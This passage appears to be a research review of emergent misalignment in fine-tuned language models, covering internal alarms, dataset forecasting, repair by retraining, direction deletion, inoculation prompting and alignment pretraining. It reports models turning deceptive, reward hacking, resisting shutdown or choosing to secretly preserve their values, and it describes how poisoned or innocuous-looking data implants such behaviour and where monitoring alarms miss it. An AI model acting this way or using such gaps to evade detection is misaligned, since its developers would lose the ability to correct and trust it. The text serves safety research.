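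It is also unclear whether the rise at 5% was a warning or a false alarm, because those models passed the test and might have kept passing it if given no more bad data. The feature perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the fine-tuning subjects that Wang and colleagues examined, but they had selected it using many of the same models, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would work on new ones.

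In one case, the feature clearly detected a change that the misalignment questions missed. A model that had learned to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on the questions, but the feature was more active than before, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

A developer might even find the feature without knowing what to look for. When Wang and colleagues ranked 2.1 million features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were in the top 100. The developer would still have to recognise which of those 100 mattered. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was fairly easy, since they already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it at will, and were studying a short fine-tune on narrow data.

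### What the first step reveals

Nadaf looked for a sign at the earliest possible moment, the first adjustment to the model's weights. The measurement uses the log-probability margin, which rises when a model finds a misaligned answer more likely compared with an aligned one. Adam, a common training algorithm, starts by moving every weight up or down by the same amount, in whichever direction reduces the error on the training examples. Nadaf calculated this step for a dataset and then how much it would move the margin on each question:

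reading = (gradient of the margin) · (direction of the first step)

The gradient shows how much the margin would change if each weight alone increased slightly. Suppose a model had only two weights, the margin's gradient was (3, −1), and the first step raised both weights equally. The reading would be 3 − 1 = 2, which is positive, so the step would move the model towards the misaligned answer.

Nadaf compared insecure code with the teaching version of the same code. The insecure version had the higher reading in 69% of 75 groups of questions, so the model was already responding to the apparent intent behind the code before any training had taken effect. The difference was small, about 7% of the effect the two versions shared.

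The readings also predicted later changes. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on each dataset and measured the margin at six points up to step 375. The margin tended to move most on the questions with the highest first-step readings, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

Most of this forecast's apparent accuracy reflects how easily the answer to each question changes under any training. Nadaf's readings are therefore much more informative about which answers will change than about which datasets are dangerous.

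These readings would be a poor way to detect dangerous datasets. On a version of the reading that can be compared across datasets, ordinary harmless chat scored 0.0233 and insecure code 0.0192, so any threshold low enough to flag the insecure code would also have flagged the chat. The small difference between the two versions of the code did not predict worse behaviour either, since the models trained on the teaching version gave slightly more misaligned answers.

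The same limitation applies to Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model's activations before harmful fine-tuning partly predict how badly the fine-tuning will affect its answer to each question. The prediction also worked on questions that weren't used to fit it, using activations from either the purely pretrained model or the instruction-trained one.

Zhang and colleagues needed scores from already misaligned models to fit their predictor. The predictor can therefore suggest which other questions a harmful fine-tune will affect, but not whether a new dataset is harmful. Testers might still catch a change sooner by concentrating on the questions most likely to be affected.

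### Checking the data before training

Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that represent traits such as evil and sycophancy, offer a more direct check on a dataset. Researchers can run the training examples through the unmodified model and measure how far its activations lie along a vector. According to Barez and colleagues, the developers of persona vectors found in 2025 that this measurement flags both whole datasets and single examples that would produce the trait.

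A developer still wouldn't know how many good datasets the check would reject. Some data could well score high without doing much harm. For example, Vetter and colleagues' web pages about villains strongly activated harmful features, but training models on them caused little misalignment. The check also covers only traits that somebody has thought to measure.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested prediction from data on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would increase a specific failure, such as deception. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. For the final test, they held back the five most capable of their 17 models and some of the datasets, so a forecaster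 had to predict how new models would respond to new data.

Their best forecaster uses a language model to read the dataset and rate how coherently it pushes towards each of 16 failures. The highest of these ratings serves as a measure of how broadly harmful the data is. To predict a particular failure, a simple formula combines this measure with the failure's own rating, how often the failure appeared in other training runs, and how often the target model already shows it. In practice, the formula predicts each failure almost entirely from the measure of broad harm, which fits the idea that models learn a general character from bad data.

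The forecaster's AUROC was 0.801. This means that, given a random case where the failure appears and a random case where it doesn't, the forecaster rates the first higher about 80% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. When half the cases were failures, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time.

That is clearly better than chance but would produce many false alarms, because only about 22% of the cases in the original test were failures. Suppose the forecaster were right about 70% of the failures and 70% of the harmless cases. Out of 1,000 cases, it would catch 154 of the 220 failures but also flag 234 of the 780 harmless ones, so about three in five of its alarms would be false. The researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match what it does in open conversation.

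Without the formula, strong language models did much worse. When asked directly for a forecast, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were correct about half the time. Models asked to predict how their own behaviour would change did worse than chance, so even if they can describe their present character, they seem poor at predicting how training will alter it.

A person reading some datasets may find almost no sign of the behaviour they will produce. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that each make a model show one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. In one of the paper's methods, a language model writes descriptions of possible datasets, and a program generates the data and fine-tunes a small model on it. The program then keeps and edits the descriptions that best produce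 the behaviour while looking natural and leaving other language models unable to guess the effect.

On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model was correct in 86%. All of these datasets had a side effect to find, while most of the cases in *Alignment Forecasting* had none, so the much better results here are not directly comparable.

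Ye and colleagues chose their datasets because they were hard to predict, so researchers would probably do better on typical ones. Some of the effects may also be weak, since a dataset could qualify with as few as three responses that showed the behaviour. Still, Ye and colleagues mention a case outside the laboratory, in which a business-skills dataset increased the dishonesty of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 after deployment. A person could read every example in such a dataset, find nothing wrong, and approve it.

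### An alarm tested on new datasets

Nghiem and colleagues came closest to testing a real alarm. They used each model's movement along their seven trait directions to estimate how often it would give misaligned answers. They calibrated the alarm on four datasets, set it to go off when the estimate passed 6%, and tested it on three other datasets, with 36 training runs and 468 saved copies of the models.

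With the best of three statistical methods, the alarm missed 4 of the 217 dangerous copies (1.8%) and went off for 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably early warnings. Another method missed almost as few dangerous copies but had a false-alarm rate of 11.6%, and the simplest did worse on both counts.

An alarm based on a single persona vector for evil was much less selective. It missed only 3.7% of the dangerous copies but flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. If nearly all of a developer's training runs were harmless, almost every alarm from this vector would be false.

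Nghiem and colleagues also checked that their alarm wasn't triggered by just any change. They trained some copies of the models on reckless answers about extreme sports and others on good answers to the same questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on the good answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on the reckless ones. Still, across four models, the alarm went off for only 0.9% of the safe copies in this experiment and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

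But the alarm seldom gave advance notice. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before misaligned answers passed 6% in four, at the same saved copy in 16, and afterwards in four. The researchers saved a copy every ten steps, so they could have missed a warning that came less than ten steps ahead. For now, the alarm is a way to notice that a model has changed that takes few resources, which may be enough if developers check it often and always check it before releasing a model.

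The alarm also depends on calibration data that includes similar cases. When the researchers left harmful advice about medicine, finance and other professional subjects out of the calibration, the alarm still missed only 7.6% of dangerous copies. When they also left out extreme sports, none of the remaining datasets had made all four models misaligned, and the alarm missed 68%. An alarm calibrated on LoRA training missed about 22% when training updated all of the same models' weights. The alarm failed on models that were misaligned from the start, and recalibration didn't make it reliable.

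The limits of transfer may help explain why Rao and colleagues found no consistent internal sign of misalignment in their cycles of risky and safe financial training. They tracked turns in the adapter's weights and the size of the training updates. The updates were generally smaller during safe training, but neither measurement reliably showed when misalignment began. Without recalibration, Nghiem and colleagues' alarm missed every dangerous copy of a Qwen2.5 model of the size Rao and colleagues used. After recalibration, it missed 16.4%.

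Rao and colleagues also measured movement in general, while Nghiem and colleagues measured it along directions chosen for their connection with good and bad conduct. The choice of directions made a large difference. When Nghiem and colleagues instead used seven unrelated traits, such as formality and humour, their alarm missed 36.9% of dangerous copies, and with random directions it missed 43.9%. Rao and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against a sudden, general shift in the weights at the moment a model turns bad, but weaker evidence against gradual movement along more meaningful directions.

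Developers can do without early warning from internal measurements if they test behaviour often and keep earlier copies of the model. Schreiber and Goldstein saw coding skill arrive well before misalignment in the DeepSeek run, and the average gap across their misaligned runs was the same. A developer who noticed the misalignment could therefore go back to the last good copy and lose little of the intended skill. This only works if the tests cover the behaviour that changes, so internal measurements are most useful for behaviour the tests miss.

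All of these alarms and forecasts concern training on examples. For reinforcement learning, Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Abahana and colleagues predicted future reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82, using signs such as a loss of variety in the model's answers. Barez and colleagues know of no published system that monitors a large training run, intervenes when a measurement leaves a preset range, and then checks that the problem is gone.

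## Can a recruited goal be reversed, removed or held in place?

If a model turns bad and its developer has no good earlier copy to go back to, the developer has to repair it. When the bad behaviour comes from a concept that researchers can find and steer, removing the behaviour is often easy, but making sure it doesn't come back is much harder.

### Repair with good examples

Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, from a single ambiguous case. Using correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well and left a score of 0.5%. One would expect this if good advice on any subject is evidence of a careful speaker.

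Such a quick repair is reassuring, but it also suggests that nothing holds the model's character firmly in place. Fewer than 150 examples undid most of the effect of 6,000, probably because the bad examples were so repetitive that most of them added little. Gradient descent also adjusts the weights to fit the current examples, without weighing them against earlier ones. A new batch of bad examples might undo the repair just as quickly. Rao and colleagues retrained a repaired Qwen model on risky financial advice, and it became misaligned again once they had matched the lengths of the good and bad answers.

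The repair may also have been less complete than it appeared from the scores. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour decreased, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the original subject reverses more of the damage, while training on another subject mainly stops it from spreading. A developer who tested a model only on general questions could therefore approve it while it still had the original flaw.

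### Deleting the direction

Good examples can repair a model even if nobody knows how it represents its bad character. Someone who does know could try to delete that representation.

When Nadaf did this throughout the harmful fine-tuning, the model didn't learn the narrow behaviour either. The score for how reliably a model gave the bad advice it had seen in training fell from 0.902 without deletion to 0.000 with it. Nadaf had decided beforehand that deletion should lower this score by no more than 5 percentage points.

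This collapse is partly due to the measurement, because the score comes from the same alignment ratings as broad misalignment, so anything that improves all of a model's answers will lower it. The two behaviours may also be hard to separate in principle, since someone who gives reckless medical advice is already reckless in at least one respect.

The trade-off was smaller in an experiment with insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, deleted a single persona direction while they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, then tested the model without the deletion. Of its coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction instead. The model still learned most of the narrow flaw, with 8.0% of its code insecure, compared with 10.4% in the control. People often write insecure code out of ignorance,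 so a model can perhaps learn to do it without becoming malicious. However, they did only one training run per condition, and some broad misalignment remained.

Deleting the direction after training has less effect. In Nadaf's already misaligned model, it removed 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). In a 32-billion-parameter model that Drake and Eberstadt had trained on bad medical advice, it reduced the rate of misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. They had to use the direction from the medical model itself, because deleting the one from the insecure-code models didn't remove the behaviour.

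Subtracting a direction can be more effective than deleting it, perhaps partly because subtraction can push a concept's strength below zero, while deletion only sets it to zero. Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment to about 1% in a misaligned Gemma 2 model by steering against a single feature. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that were best at causing misalignment didn't reliably suppress it across models trained on different subjects.

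These interventions change the model's activations while it runs, but not its weights. The bad behaviour can therefore return once the developer stops intervening, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the intervention.

### Why Nadaf's weight edits failed

A permanent repair would have to change the weights. Nadaf tried three edits after training, and none of them worked.

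One edit was meant to remove the model's standing tendency to be bad while keeping its ability to portray a bad character on request. If anything, it weakened the ability more than the tendency, although the difference was within the margin of error. In another edit, Nadaf subtracted the part associated with the persona from the weight changes that had made three published models misaligned. That part was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment.

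For the remaining edit, Nadaf changed the weights so that certain parts of the network could no longer write into the persona subspace. To check whether the disposition had gone, Nadaf added the subspace back to the activations at increasing strengths. If the edit had removed the disposition, the edited model should have needed a stronger push than the unedited one before it began to favour misaligned answers, but it did not. When Nadaf searched for the persona directions again, about 97% of what turned up lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

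The difference between activations and weights helps explain these failures. A model computes new activations for every token, using weights spread across many layers. A direction in the activations shows where the result appears, but not necessarily which weights produced it. Erasing that result from the activations doesn't stop the weights from producing it again.

An experiment during training supports this explanation. Nadaf prevented certain weights from changing along the subspace, instead of deleting it from the activations. The model became as misaligned as it did without the restriction (26.6% against 26.7%) and learned the narrow behaviour nearly as well. Training had produced the same disposition through other weight changes.

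Permanent removal may still be possible, because all three edits used the same simple method to translate the persona directions into weights, and that method selected weights that have little to do with misalignment. The harmful training had concentrated its changes in a different small set of weight directions, which Nadaf calls the write core. Nadaf hasn't tried to edit the write core of a finished model. Nadaf also tested the edits only by measuring the probabilities of prepared answers, not by having the edited models write their own.

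Nadaf tried to prevent a harmful fine-tune from changing the write core. This made misaligned answers somewhat less probable, but the share of misaligned answers in what the model wrote fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. It also greatly weakened the model's ability to portray a capable bad character on request. The margin that measures this ability fell from 9.31 to 3.50, whereas it was 9.56 when the same restriction was applied to a random set of weight directions. A developer might not accept that loss, because a model may need the same ability to write a convincing villain or anticipate how a fraudster would behave.

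### When steering away backfires

Subtracting the persona direction as a precaution during harmful training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tried it while fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice. Over three training runs, the subtraction raised the average rate of broadly misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size didn't raise the rate in any run.

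They think training compensates for the subtraction. For example, if the model needs the persona at a strength of 3 to reproduce the bad advice, and the researchers subtract 4 throughout training, the weights have to produce a strength of 7. When the researchers stop subtracting, the model has the persona at a strength of 7, rather than the 3 it would have acquired without the subtraction.

The reverse can work for the same reason. Chen and colleagues added the persona vector for a bad trait during training to stop the model from acquiring it. If the researchers supply a strength of 3, training doesn't have to change the weights to produce it, so the trait is absent when the researchers stop adding the vector. Deleting a direction entirely also avoids the compensation, at least along that direction, because whatever the weights produce there is removed before it can affect the answer.

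Even so, attempts to block a trait during training can sometimes fail. Nadaf cites a study by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) in which a penalty on features linked to misalignment worked at first, but misalignment returned on a second pass through the data. Nadaf's own method, complete deletion, still worked on a second pass. A penalty discourages one route to the bad behaviour, but training can still produce it through another.

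### Giving bad examples an innocent explanation

Inoculation prompting, which Wichers et al. and Tan et al. both described in 2025, changes the training data rather than the model's activations. For example, a developer who has to train a model on code with security holes adds a request for insecure code to each training prompt, then leaves the request out when people use the model.

The request, like the teaching version of the insecure-code data, changes what each example reveals about the speaker, because a careful programmer might well supply a security hole that the user asked for. In the earlier worked example, where each bad example favoured a reckless speaker by 2 to 1, the probability of recklessness reached 93% after 17 examples. If the request reduced that ratio to 1.05 to 1, the probability after the same 17 examples would be about 0.02%.

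Drake and Eberstadt tested a version of this in which the prompts presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. In their instruction-trained model, this framing reduced broadly misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero, and the model's activations hardly moved along the persona direction. The model also became better at writing coherent code, and the share of its code that was insecure fell from 28% to 10%.

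Nadaf found a similar effect at the first step of training, which pushed the model less towards misaligned answers when the explanation was added. A scrambled text of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect, so the meaning of the explanation mattered. Nadaf did not continue this experiment to the end of training, so the result supports the account of how inoculation starts to work but doesn't show how well it lasts.

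Inoculation takes few resources and doesn't require access to activations. But developers have to know what is wrong with their data before they can ask for it in the prompt, which would be difficult when even experts can't see a dataset's side effects. Nadaf also cites evidence from Dubiński and colleagues (2026) that behaviour suppressed by common interventions can return in some contexts.

### Changing the characters in the training text

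Developers could also start earlier and change which AI characters a model learns about in pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more models, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the text, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

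The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations, such as one where an AI could secretly preserve its own values in its successor. Some of the questions came from articles about AI safety, and the added documents covered similar situations. Others came from a textbook that the researchers had not used when they generated the documents. Before any post-training, the models chose the bad action this often:

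| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and their effect carried over to the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised the right choice in particular situations. Adding good examples also worked better than removing text about AI, which leaves the model with few examples, good or bad, of how AI systems act in difficult situations.

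All four models then went through the same post-training, first on more than two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The advantage remained after further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code.

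The effect of the bad examples was less consistent. After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added these documents only late in pretraining, the harm remained after post-training.

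The researchers trained just one small model for each condition. The models only chose between two described actions, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning for reasoning. The results show that pretraining can influence an assistant's default character, but not how much of that influence would remain after the much heavier training that leading companies use.

More importantly for whether a character can be held in place, training on examples of well-behaved AIs did not consistently protect models against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on those examples.

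The worked example suggests a possible reason. Making a reckless speaker a hundred times less likely in advance delayed the jump by only six examples, which would make little difference in a dataset with thousands of bad examples. Pretraining might still help when a few dozen bad examples slip into an otherwise good dataset, and researchers could test this by varying the number of bad examples.

### The same handle for everyone

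A single concept that influences many answers could make a goal both easier for people to read and quicker for training to change. Researchers can find a persona direction by comparing answers on various subjects because much the same difference appears in all of them. For the same reason, training on one of those subjects affects the others. If a model's bad behaviour consisted of many separate habits, auditors would have trouble finding it, but a bad example that changed one habit would not affect the others.

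Drake and Eberstadt's main experiment offers some support for this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in several ways. For some versions they used LoRA, where a setting called the rank controls how many weights can be trained, and for one they trained all the weights. They then measured each version's broad misalignment and how closely the change in its activations pointed along the persona direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.

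| Training method | Broadly misaligned answers | Alignment of the change with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The version with all its weights trained still learned to write insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt think it had enough trainable weights to learn the flaw directly, while the low-rank versions had to strengthen a persona that already existed. They found that pushing the model towards that persona made the insecure code easier to predict before training, but made almost no difference after all the weights had been trained.

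An auditor who tracked only the persona direction would have been most likely to notice the rank 1 model, which was also the most broadly misaligned. They would have seen no warning in the fully trained model, whose flaw was confined to code. At least in this experiment, the same thing that made the change broad also made it easier to detect.

The pattern has limits. Smaller Qwen models showed little broad misalignment at any rank. Training all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice still made about 22% of its answers misaligned, so a developer can't rely on training more weights to keep a flaw narrow. The persona directions for different subjects are also less alike than the idea of a single bad character suggests. Their similarity was between 0.03 and 0.27 after Drake and Eberstadt corrected for the tendency of all activations to point in similar directions.

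Being able to read a direction also does not give someone full control over it. In a seven-billion-parameter model, steering towards the persona while training on code did not produce broad misalignment. Together with Nadaf's failed edits, this suggests that auditors and training often act on the same disposition in different ways.

This difference favours whoever trains the model next. To remove a bad character, a developer has to find it, work out which weights produce it and avoid damaging anything useful. Someone with a few thousand bad examples can train one in without knowing any of this, because gradient descent finds weights that produce it. Wang and colleagues warn that attackers could do this by slipping harmful examples into a company's fine-tuning data. Low-rank LoRA is also one of the cheapest ways to fine-tune a model, so outside users are especially likely to choose it.

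Developers can use good examples just as easily, so they have the advantage as long as they are the last to train the model. They lose that advantage when they publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model without checking the result. Nadaf planned to build a restriction into the weights that would withstand hostile fine-tuning, but only if the bad disposition proved separable from the ability to portray a bad character. The test found no sign that the two were separable, and Nadaf never built the restriction.
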